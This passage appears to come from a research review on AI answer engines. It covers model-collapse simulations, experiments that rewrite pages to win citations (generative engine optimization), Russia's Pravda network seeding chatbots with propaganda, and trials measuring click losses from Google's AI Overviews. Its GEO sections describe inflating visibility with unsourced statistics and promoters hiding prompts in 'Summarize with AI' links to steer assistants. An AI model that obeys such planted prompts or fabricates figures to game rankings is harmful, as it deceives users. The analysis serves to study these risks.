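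By that definition, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the largest set of simulations, the originals stayed available and the model's articles competed with them in a search. The share of these simulations that had collapsed rose from 7% to 74% over up to 30 rounds. Luck partly determined which names survived. The game Half-Life appeared in all ten first-round answers to the video game question but disappeared from later answers, and repeated runs of another question ended with different lists.

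AI authorship alone did not cause the collapse. In one set of simulations, the researchers' detector classified about 40% of the original sources as AI-generated, yet only 3% of the questions had collapsed at the start. The models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Much of this advantage remained when Druck and Smith compared only sources with top marks for relevance, organization and directness. The researchers could not tell whether the models cited these articles more often because of the familiar style or because the articles gave the same answer the models already favored.

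Labels showing whether a human or an AI wrote a text might weaken such preferences. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that models given this information can favor sources labeled as human. But few web pages carry a reliable label.

Druck and Smith's simulation is close to a worst case, because every new article repeats the model's answer to the exact question asked next, and nobody publishes anything else. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Yu and colleagues' experiment does, but its AI pages never draw on earlier AI pages, so the 20th is no further from the originals than the first.

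Neither simulation models a decline in the human pages. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the ten originals stay in the pool unchanged, as if the island author kept working no matter how few readers she had. If she stopped, pages built from her guide would all go out of date together. The experiment could not detect this because its reference answers are also fixed, so a page that still named the old pier would count as correct.

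## Experiments in rewriting pages for answer engines

An author who loses readers to AI answers can try to make their pages more prominent in those answers. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or rewriting pages so that answer engines use, cite or recommend them. Most experiments on GEO measure how much of an answer comes from a page or how early the answer cites it, but a page can do well on either measure without being visited.

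### The first GEO experiment

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice and set the pattern for later tests. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and had it write an answer with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways, and GPT-3.5 answered again.

They measured a page's visibility by adding up, over the sentences that cite it,

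words in the sentence × e^(−position of the sentence / number of sentences),

and dividing by the number of words in the answer. In a ten-sentence answer, a word in the first sentence counts about 2.5 times as much as one in the last. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five pages always shared a fixed total, set here at 100.

The chosen page scored 19.3 on average without rewriting. Adding quotations raised its score to 27.2, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, complains that commercial claims often present the 40% figure as a promise of high rankings in ChatGPT. The experiment showed only that a page could gain a larger share of one answer when the model had already been given that page.

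The added material did not have to be true. In one example, on whether robots should replace human workers, the rewrite inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" without a source, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. If an answer engine favors numbers without checking them, authors have a reason to make them up.

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added source citations to every page, the visibility of Google's top result fell by 30.3% and that of the fifth result rose by 115.1%. They saw this as good news for small sites that struggle in ordinary search. But total visibility is fixed, so the fifth page's gain came from the other pages, and it looks larger as a percentage if that page started with a small share.

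### Learning what an engine prefers

AutoGEO replaces these fixed recipes with rules learned from the engine. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presented the system at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each query, the system finds the two source pages that differ most in visibility, and a language model explains why the engine might have used one more than the other. Further prompts condense thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules, such as covering all the key aspects of a topic. A language model then rewrites pages to follow the rules.

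The rules for engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude models overlapped by 79% to 84%. The rules varied more by subject than by engine. Those for shopping questions overlapped with those for general questions by only 35% to 40%, and put more weight on step-by-step instructions and clear recommendations.

The next table compares visibility in the two studies. They used the same set of test questions but different source pages.

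| Change to the page | GPT-3.5 engine, first GEO experiment | Gemini engine, AutoGEO study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| More keywords | 17.7 | 18.1 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| AutoGEO rewrite | not tested | 34.9 |

Adding statistics raised visibility by 31% in the first study and by 2% in the second, so a technique that works on one engine may do little on another. Fixed strategies also work better on some pages than on others. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that existing rewriting strategies failed on nearly half of the pages it examined.

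AutoGEO's largest gain came on research questions, where rewriting a page raised its share of the Gemini engine's answer from 20% to 44%. The other four pages' combined share fell from 80% to 56%, so the answer depends much more on whether one author got the facts right.

Wu, Zhong and colleagues conclude that AutoGEO preserves the quality of answers. Their results support this for the Gemini engine, whose answers to research questions scored slightly higher for clarity and insight. But for the engine built on Claude 3 Haiku, precision, which measures how faithful an answer is to its sources, fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on research questions and from 83.5 to 78.8 on general ones, though it rose on shopping questions. All three engines used small, cheap models, and stronger ones may handle rewritten pages better.

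### When competitors do the same

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested page rewrites on about 1,900 queries in six domains. Three involved recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and three involved answering questions (general web questions, news and debates). The paper measured how many places earlier an answer cited a page after it was rewritten.

Only three of 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant improvement, and none was in question answering. The best method put a summary for the language model at the top of the page, which moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average. Adding statistics moved pages down by about half a place on web questions. With Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of GPT-4o mini, no rewriting method helped significantly.

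The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more. Moving an unchanged page to the best position in that order improved its citation by 2.77 places in retail and 0.87 on web questions.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the first GEO experiment to the choice of measure, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without being cited first. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the earlier visibility score also gave more weight to early sentences and still rose. The two studies also used different models and pages.

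The benchmark also tested what happens as more competitors adopt the same method. For the two best methods, the average gain per adopter shrank steadily and approached zero when everyone had adopted. This is partly arithmetic, because ten products can't all move up a list of ten. Rewriting stops helping authors beat their rivals once everyone does it, but a measure based on position can't show whether the answers got better or worse. Every author still bears the cost of rewriting, because anyone who stops may fall behind. That cost can be very low. For example, AutoGEO has a small version that costs less than 1% as much to run as the full one.

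### Getting retrieved and getting visits

These experiments all give the page to the model directly, whereas a real page first has to be retrieved. Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved).

A rewrite can raise the last factor and lower the second. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that restored the retrieval step, using 171,003 documents. Rewriting the main text of pages reduced their appearances in the top 20 by about 9%, their appearances in the final top ten by 16%, and their citations by 6%. If the model cited only pages from the top ten, a rewritten page that reached the top ten was about 12% more likely to be cited than an original page that did (0.94 / 0.84). Given source bias, one might have expected rewriting to help pages at the retrieval stage. It may have hurt them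 because GEO rewrites add material, which can dilute a page's match with the query.

There is even less evidence on visits. In one website study that Martinez reviews, visits from ChatGPT rose by a factor of 5.7 after the owners optimized some pages. But visits to the untouched pages had already risen by a factor of 3.5 because ChatGPT was growing. In a statistical comparison, the extra effect of optimization was estimated at a factor of 1.82, but a placebo check did not rule out chance. In the 45 studies, Martinez found no technique that had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page or on what readers do next.

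### Twenty rounds of imitation

A single rewrite leaves out what happens when authors keep copying whatever is winning. *CHASE* simulates this with pages from C-SEO Bench, using 20 queries in each of the six domains and five to ten pages per query. Each of its 20 rounds follows the same procedure:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each query five times, starting from a different random order each time. The simulation averages the five rankings.
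2. **Find the features of winners.** The top 10% of pages count as winners. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method for telling two groups apart, compares them with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and citations. The five features that separate the groups most strongly form the winning profile, with the winners' averages as targets.
3. **Rewrite.** Each losing page has about a 29% chance of a rewrite. GPT-5.4 mini moves it toward the targets, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing. Winners stay as they are.
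4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the pages for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The simulation uses three separate models so that none of them judges its own writing. The researchers ran it with five random seeds so that the result would not depend on one lucky run. They also checked that ranking is a fair stand-in for citation. When the ranking model wrote answers from the same pages, a cited page outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

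The main result is that the correlation between a page's closeness to the winning profile and its judged quality fell in all six domains. The drop ranged from 0.018 (books) to 0.107 (web questions) and averaged 0.068. This is small on a scale from −1 to 1, and the correlation remained positive in every domain. Still, if rises and falls were equally likely and the domains were independent, all six would fall only one time in 64.

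Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail. The pages also didn't become much more alike, although the H in CHASE stands for "homogenization". Their average similarity changed by at most 0.014 in any domain, on a measure where 1 means identical.

A likely explanation is that weaker pages came to look like the winners without gaining their substance, since the rewriter was not supposed to add facts. This made the winning profile a poorer guide to quality. The correlation is between quality and the profile, not between quality and ranking, so it does not mean that the top-ranked pages got worse.

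The researchers tested whether any repeated rewriting would have the same effect by replacing the winners' features with randomly chosen targets. They ran this control with three seeds in each of three domains. The table shows the change in the correlation.

| Domain | Rewriting toward winners | Rewriting toward random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
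| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Copying winners weakened the correlation more than copying random targets did in all three domains. In news, random targets produced about a third of the fall that winners did, so some of the effect there may come from rewriting in general. A second control kept ranking the pages without rewriting them. Their similarity stayed the same in retail and debate, but this adds little because unchanged pages can't become more or less alike.

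Rewriting also introduced invented content, which an audit found in 3.4% of 3,472 rewrites. A page that never won would go through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the six rewrites contains invented content is roughly 18%.

The simulated authors copy the current winners without considering what rivals will do or how the next ranking might change. They also see what wins much more clearly than real authors do. The ranker never changes, whereas a search company could stop rewarding a feature once everyone has copied it, or retrain its ranker on the new pages, which would create the kind of loop that performative prediction describes. Nobody in the simulation gives up writing or goes out to learn anything new, so it tests imitation and doesn't cover the island author's decision about whether to make another trip.

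### Companies that rank themselves first

On the real web, one popular tactic is for a company to publish a list of the "best" products of some kind and put its own at the top. Allsopp (2025) examined 26,283 source URLs in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, a study for the search-marketing company Ahrefs. Recently updated "best" lists were the most prominent type of page among ChatGPT's sources, and some of them ranked their own publisher first.

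*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026), produced for Peec AI, tracked 232,000 citations of software lists over the 12 weeks from December 2025. About 11% of the citations went to self-promoting lists, according to Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles*. The share was 3.6% for ChatGPT and just over 10% for Google's AI Mode and Perplexity, and it showed no sign of declining over the period. The figures cover one unusually list-heavy niche, and Peec AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on visibility in AI answers.

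Google may have started to separate citing a company's page from recommending the company. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors*, the search-marketing specialist Lily Ray compared AI Overviews for 100 business queries on three dates between April and June 2026. She concluded that an answer could still cite a company's list while recommending the company's rivals.

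During those months, Google added AI responses to the wording of its spam rules, which it can enforce against sites. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. The timing fits Ray's observation but doesn't establish that enforcement caused it.

These lists are weak evidence that answer engines changed what companies publish, because a "best" list can attract readers through ordinary search too.

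### Political claims written for machines

The Pravda network is a clearer case of writing for machines. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network's approximately 150 pro-Kremlin websites published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, thought the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

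NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study that tested four chatbots that April, found that only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim. The study criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. Because the study used different prompts and fewer chatbots, the gap between 33% and 5% does not measure NewsGuard's error.

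Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The study therefore attributes the citations to data voids (subjects with little credible coverage) and finds little evidence of deliberate manipulation. But these explanations overlap, because a network that invents a detailed claim also creates a subject that no reputable outlet has covered. Germain's hot-dog page succeeded in the same way.

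A newer test suggests that chatbots now handle such claims fairly well. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked 30 questions about 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. Six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries on search pages did worse but still debunked most of them, although Microsoft Bing's failed more often than not. AI answers cited state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. The questions were new, so the results can't show how much chatbots have improved since 2025.

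The companies responded partly by fixing individual answers. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Such fixes help with known falsehoods, but a network that publishes millions of articles can spread new ones.

### Does GEO improve pages?

Much of the best-supported GEO advice would also help readers. Martinez recommends relevant, complete and clearly structured pages with verifiable facts, and AutoGEO's rules include providing depth and explanation. If the island author added the date of her last visit and a link to the ferry timetable, her guide would be better for everyone. *CHASE* is also somewhat reassuring, since average quality did not collapse even after 20 rounds of imitation.

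A language model can make a page look checked at almost no cost. Someone with 200 unchecked guides can add "checked this spring" to every one, while an author who visits an island to check a guide has to pay for the ferry. If an answer engine can't tell the difference, it favors the page that was cheaper to produce. The rewriting experiments don't test whether engines can tell the difference, because they mostly had language models rework existing pages and didn't compare those pages with new first-hand reporting.

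Evidence on whether engines reward good sourcing is also mixed. Adding citations raised visibility in the first GEO experiment but brought no significant gain in C-SEO Bench. In some *CHASE* domains, pages with more signs of evidence, such as citations, were less likely to win after controlling for other features. These are correlations, so they don't prove that citing sources hurts a page's chances.

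Advertising is the more serious objection. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, point out that search pages label paid placements, whereas promotion can enter an AI answer as ordinary evidence. GEO companies also spread optimized posts across platforms such as Reddit, where readers and models may treat them as independent opinions. They also cite a Microsoft report of promoters hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" links to steer assistants toward particular companies.

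Martinez proposes four tests for separating useful edits from manipulation. The rewrite must not change the facts, the evidence must be real, the page must contain no hidden commands to the model, and the author must disclose any commercial interest and treat competitors fairly. An accurate "best" list could pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. Disclosing the publisher on the page helps only readers who open it, unless the answer engine repeats the disclosure.

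## A randomized trial of Google's AI Overviews

A page cited in an AI answer may still get few visits. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) measured how many clicks AI Overviews take from websites by hiding the overviews from some Google users and leaving them in place for others.

Earlier studies had mostly compared searches that produced an overview with searches that didn't. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary result in about 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one, as MediaPost reported. But Google chooses which searches get an overview. Someone who asks when the next full moon is might not click on anything, with or without an overview. If many of the searches that get overviews are like that, the comparison would make overviews look more harmful than they are.

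### Hiding the overviews

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited people in the United States through Prolific, which pays volunteers to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular activity. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the trial, according to PPC Land.

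Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches, results and clicks on a desktop computer for two weeks. A random draw put each person in one of three groups:

- 396 people used Google as normal.
- 374 people saw no AI Overviews, because the extension removed them and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people got AI Mode for every search.

The extension recorded whether Google had produced an overview before removing it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the first two groups on only the searches that triggered one. The remaining searches served as a placebo because they looked the same in both groups, so any difference there had to come from something other than the overviews. More than 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

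### Clicks with and without an overview

The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of them triggered an overview. The April draft of the paper gives these averages:

| | Overviews left in place | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
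| **Other searches (placebo)** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

An overview reduced organic clicks by 38% and made a zero-click search 33% more likely, a rise of 18 percentage points. A June revision, based on slightly fewer searches, changed the 38% to 39.8% and the 33% to 34.5%. The revised figures appear in the abstract of Agarwal's July 2026 talk, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*.

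Nearly all of the loss in clicks came from people who didn't click on anything. Searches that led to at least one click averaged about 1.3 or 1.4 clicks, with or without an overview.

On the placebo searches, the group without overviews clicked slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Subtracting it anyway would leave a loss of about 35%. After the main two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the two groups as a further check. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen told Seufert that about 60% of participants had kept the extension, and that organic clicks again rose when overviews were hidden.

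The older comparisons were between different searches, some with an overview and some without. In this trial, that method would have slightly exaggerated the effect of overviews. Among people using Google as normal, 28% of searches with an overview led to a click, compared with 50% of those without one, which makes the rate 44% lower. In the randomized comparison, the rate fell from 46% to 28%, a 39% drop.

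These click rates are far higher than Pew's, and different definitions may explain part of the difference. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found a rate of 15% without overviews, as Pew did. It counted a click only if the next page a person visited was one of the links on the results page. It also counted every visit to a results page, while Agarwal and Sen counted unique searches.

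### The loss across all searches

A loss of 38% applies only to searches with an overview. If 42% of searches have one and the rest yield 0.63 organic clicks each, the average number of clicks per search is

with overviews: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525

without overviews: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622.

That is a loss of about 16% of all organic clicks. Other figures in the draft imply similar losses. Across all searches, including the small placebo difference, people made 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 with them hidden, a loss of 19%. Hiding overviews added 7.6 clicks per person over two weeks to the 51 that people otherwise made, which implies a loss of about 13%.

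The total loss would grow if Google showed overviews more often. Agarwal and Sen mention that *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found overviews on 67% of a curated list of queries. At that share, the same calculation gives a loss of about 25%, provided that the additional overviews deter clicks at the same rate as the existing ones.

Overviews could also affect the total by making people search more. The group with Overviews averaged 98 searches per person, and the group without them averaged about five fewer, a difference well within chance. But the margin of error runs from 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so a noticeable effect in either direction is still possible.

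### Which pages lost clicks

More than 80% of the overviews appeared at the very top of the page. In those searches, people averaged 0.60 organic clicks per search without the overview and 0.32 with it. When the overview would have appeared lower down, hiding it made almost no difference (0.69 against 0.68). Moving overviews down might not restore the clicks, because Google chooses their position and may put them lower on searches where people want to visit a website anyway.

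With an overview at the top, clicks per search on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12, on the second from 0.09 to 0.04, and on the third from 0.05 to 0.02. The first result lost the most clicks, but all three lost roughly half or more.

The effect also depended on the type of search. In the June revision, PPC Land reports, hiding overviews added 0.26 clicks to searches for information, which made up 71% of the sample. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or searches by people wanting to buy or do something, but they had fewer of these. A traveller looking for a car-free route around an island is searching for information, so the island guide's author is in the most exposed group.

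A citation would help the island author little. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that links inside AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks. They also doubt that letting publishers opt out of overviews would bring back much traffic. If the island author withdrew her guide from overviews, Google could still answer from other pages, and the traveller would still see that answer above her link.

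### Were the lost visits worth having?

Google has argued that AI Overviews improve the quality of the visits websites receive. In August 2025, before the trial, its head of search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that their average quality had risen. Reid defined a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly go back. Google had also dismissed Pew's study, saying its method was flawed and its queries unrepresentative.

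The June revision tested the claim about quality with three measures: whether people used the back button to return to the results, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference between the groups on any of them. If overviews mainly removed worthless visits, the remaining visits should have scored better on these measures.

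This test can miss modest differences. Suppose that people quickly leave after 20% of the visits they still make when shown an overview, and that they would have done so after 40% of the visits lost to overviews. The group without overviews makes both kinds of visit, so its rate would be about 28%. The 20-point difference between the kinds of visit would appear as a difference of only eight points between the groups. But if nearly all the lost visits had been worthless, the rate in the group without overviews would have been about 50%, a difference the test would be likely to detect.

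Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension couldn't observe, or might see effects in a much larger sample. But the trial found no improvement on the measure closest to Reid's definition.

Reid's claim about volume is easier to reconcile with the trial. Google compared one year with the next, whereas Agarwal and Sen compared people with and without overviews at the same time. If overviews remove 16% of organic clicks, an increase of about 18% in searches would offset the loss. Reid wrote that people were searching more but gave no figures. Even if total clicks stayed stable, websites would get fewer visits than they would have from the same searches without overviews.

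### What users thought

Removing the overviews sent more people to websites, but they did not report a worse experience. At the end of the trial, participants in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Both groups averaged about 4 out of 5 on all three, with negligible differences between them.

Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, cites the trial to urge regulators to act and concludes that overviews give users nothing. That conclusion is too strong, because the survey is better evidence that users didn't miss the overviews than that the overviews were useless. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that an overview might make a search slightly more convenient in a way people forget within two weeks. Someone who saves 20 seconds on a search has gained something, even if it doesn't change their opinion of Google.

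### AI Mode and a second trial

The group that got AI Mode made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as normal. They also gave Google much lower ratings, including 2.9 for satisfaction. But many more of them dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get the ordinary results back. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat this part of the trial as exploratory.

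People who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the true ratings may be even lower. The effect of dropout on clicks is harder to predict. If people who like visiting websites left first, the remaining group would have clicked less even on ordinary Google, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of AI Mode. Counting a whole conversation as one search tends to understate that effect, because it assigns clicks from several questions to a single search.

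Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues published a second randomized trial, with 1,100 people, in August 2026. The table compares its main results, as Lazuk describes them in *Examining New Research* (2026), with those of Agarwal and Sen. It gives the change, relative to ordinary Google, in the share of searches that led to a visit to an outside website.

| | Agarwal and Sen | Wang, Gleason and colleagues |
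|---|---|---|
| AI features removed | +10 points | +8.8 points |
| AI Mode for every search | −10 points | −18.8 points |

The two trials produced very similar results when they removed AI features, although the second removed AI Mode as well as AI Overviews. Their results for AI Mode differ much more. Participants in the second trial used AI Mode for one week, according to Dobler's *Studie* (2026), and the two teams may have counted searches within a conversation differently.

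In the second trial, AI Mode reduced visits to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia. It also lowered people's satisfaction and their trust in the information they found. Some complained that they saw fewer sources or had trouble reaching a particular website. The share of people using rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points, so websites may have recovered some of the lost visits through those engines. People who choose AI Mode for a question that suits it may have a better experience than people who have to use it for everything.

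Aral, Li and Zuo describe other experiments in which people who searched with a language model asked for and read a narrower range of views than people who used ordinary search results. They also report that references made people trust AI search results more. Few people click on those references, so a citation may make an answer more convincing without bringing readers to the cited page.

### What the trial can't measure

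Agarwal and Sen's participants were paid volunteers who did much of their browsing on a desktop computer. The results may not apply to phones, where an overview can fill most of the screen, or to people who would never install tracking software. The sample was also smaller than the roughly 1,500 people planned in the preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). This matters little for the main result, because they estimated in the preregistration that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. The smaller sample is more of a problem for measuring rare events, such as ad clicks, and for comparing types of search.

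Two weeks is also too short to show how habits develop. Sen suggested to Seufert that people might learn to scroll past overviews, which would shrink the effect, or that Google might move toward something like AI Mode, which would enlarge it. The main result is an average over many websites, so it can't show whether some kinds of site gain readers. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, 2026) examines that question for Reddit.

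The trial gives strong evidence for the first link in the feedback loop, the effect of AI answers on attention, but it did not measure what publishers wrote afterward. A longer trial would not have shown this either, because both groups searched the same web. If an author stopped checking a page, it would go out of date for both groups.

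## Natural experiments on Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Overflow

Researchers studying how whole websites respond to AI answers have to wait for a natural experiment, in which a company makes a change that reaches some groups and not others. Google has created several with AI Overviews. It launched them across the United States in May 2024, added six countries that August and more than 100 in October, and doesn't let them cite adult content.

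The studies that use these changes measure different outcomes: visits to a site, contributions (anything people write there, from full articles to one-line comments), and quality, meaning whether the writing is accurate and useful. These outcomes don't always move together. A site can lose readers while its writers stay, and its content can become less accurate even as the amount of text grows.

### Difference-in-differences

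Suppose Wikipedia has an article about the island in English and another in German, with these monthly visits from search engines:

| | Before AI Overviews | After |
|---|---|---|
| English article | 1,000 | 855 |
| German article | 200 | 190 |

The English article lost 14.5% of its visits, but a bad summer for island holidays could have caused the drop. The German article, which lost 5%, helps separate that explanation from the effect of AI Overviews, because most German readers did not have them yet. Assuming the English article would also have lost 5% without AI Overviews, it would have had 950 visits, and its actual 855 visits are 10% fewer. This method is called difference-in-differences because it compares one change with another.

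The method's weak point is its assumption of parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nothing had happened to either. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand.

The calculation can also use counts instead of percentages. The English article lost 145 visits and the German one lost 10, a difference of 135, or 13.5% of the English article's original 1,000. This assumes that the English article would otherwise have lost the same *number* of visits as the German one, although it started with five times as many. When the groups differ this much in size, the choice between counts and percentages can change the answer a lot.

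### Search visits to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied the method to Wikipedia in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. The September 2026 version compares about 500,000 English articles with the German articles on the same subjects, and about 531,000 with the French ones, from December 2023 to December 2024. After the American launch, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German articles and by 4.82% relative to the French. Across English Wikipedia, that would be a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month, according to Position Zéro's *Quels effets les AI Overviews ont-ils sur Wikipédia ?* (2026).

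The effect on people who saw AI Overviews was larger than the average, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States at the time. If Americans accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by 12% to 14%, close to the roughly 16% that the randomized trial implies for all websites. The true drop among readers who had AI Overviews is probably smaller, because readers in Britain and India also had them from August.

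### Why the estimate fell from 15% to 5%

The first version of the study, from February 2026, put the loss at about 15%, and other papers have repeated that number. Several things changed between the versions:

| | February version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All page views, daily | Visits from search engines, monthly |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese | German, French |
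| Period | October 2023 to August 2024 | December 2023 to December 2024 |
| Start of AI Overviews | First American tests, 22 March 2024 | Full American launch, May 2024 |
| Main calculation | Counts | Percentages |

The switch from counts to percentages probably lowered the figure more than the new outcome and the new comparison languages did, though Position Zéro attributes the lower figure to those two changes. In the February data, the average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242 views or 16.6%. The average article in the other four languages fell from about 153 to 133, a loss of 21 views or 13.5%. Subtracting the counts gives a loss of about 221 views, or 15% of the English average, while comparing the percentages gives a loss of 3.5%. The February paper also reported the 3.5% figure, as a check on its main result.

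So the 15% did not mean that English readership had fallen 15% further than readership in the other languages. When both versions are expressed as percentages, the estimate rose slightly, from 3.5% to about 5%.

The February version also divided articles by subject. The loss was largest for culture (19.6%) and smallest for science and technology (7.4%). These figures are also based on counts, so they are probably too high. The pattern is plausible because a short summary can answer a question about a film star more easily than one about thermodynamics.

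### Google's objection and other doubts

Google disputes the use of these referral figures, according to Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026). Position Zéro reports that Google argues the data combine visits from all search engines and so can't isolate Google's effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reply that Google supplies most of the visits and that their method relies on the date of Google's launch.

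The reply is convincing on this point because Google has about 90% of the search market. For the other engines to have caused the whole 5% loss, the visits they send to English Wikipedia would have had to fall by about half. Combining the engines is more likely to make Google's effect look slightly smaller than to create a false one.

Chatbots are a more serious alternative explanation. Some people switched from search engines to chatbots for certain questions in 2024, and the German and French comparisons remove that effect only if chatbots spread equally fast in all three languages.

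Reid has also complained that outside reports blame AI features for traffic changes that began before Google introduced them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan checked for this by treating March 2024 as the launch date, and found no significant fall in English visits at that false date.

Other checks are less reassuring. The estimate stays clearly below zero only if monthly drift between English and German after the launch was at most 40% as large as the biggest monthly drift before it. For French, the limit is 35%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider this robust, but drifts as large as the biggest one before the launch could account for the whole effect if they kept recurring in the same direction.

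The estimated loss depends heavily on which language English is compared with. Japan had no AI Overviews until August 2024, so the researchers compared 315,054 pairs of English and Japanese articles up to July. Average monthly search visits fell from 5,836 to 4,947 for the English articles and rose from 926 to 941 for the Japanese ones, a relative loss of 16.5% for English. This is three times the loss found in the German and French comparisons. Some of the gap could come from the shorter period or the different set of articles. Readers' habits may also have been changing differently in each language for reasons unrelated to Google. English Wikipedia probably lost search visits to AI Overviews, but 5% is a rough estimate.

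More recently, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human traffic to Wikipedia was 8% lower between March and August 2025 than a year earlier, according to Cyber Daily's *Wikipedia says AI is hurting traffic* (2025). The foundation blamed generative AI and social media. This figure is harder to interpret because it covers all languages and all routes to the site, with no comparison group. The foundation had also just reclassified some apparently human traffic, much of it from Brazil, as bot traffic.

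### More comments on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities, called subreddits, where people post submissions and comment on them. Zhang, Cui and Zhang studied 105,012 subreddits from January 2024 to July 2025. Google's ordinary results can link to all of them, but AI Overviews can't cite the 34,329 that consist mostly of adult content, so these served as the comparison group. They dated the change to 15 August 2024, when AI Overviews reached countries outside the United States.

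| Comments per community per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary communities | 105.4 | 114.5 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 |

Ordinary communities gained 9.2 comments a day while adult communities lost 3.4, a difference of 12.6, or 12.0% of the ordinary communities' original level. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4% on the same basis, so the extra comments came mainly from additional people, not from regulars writing more.

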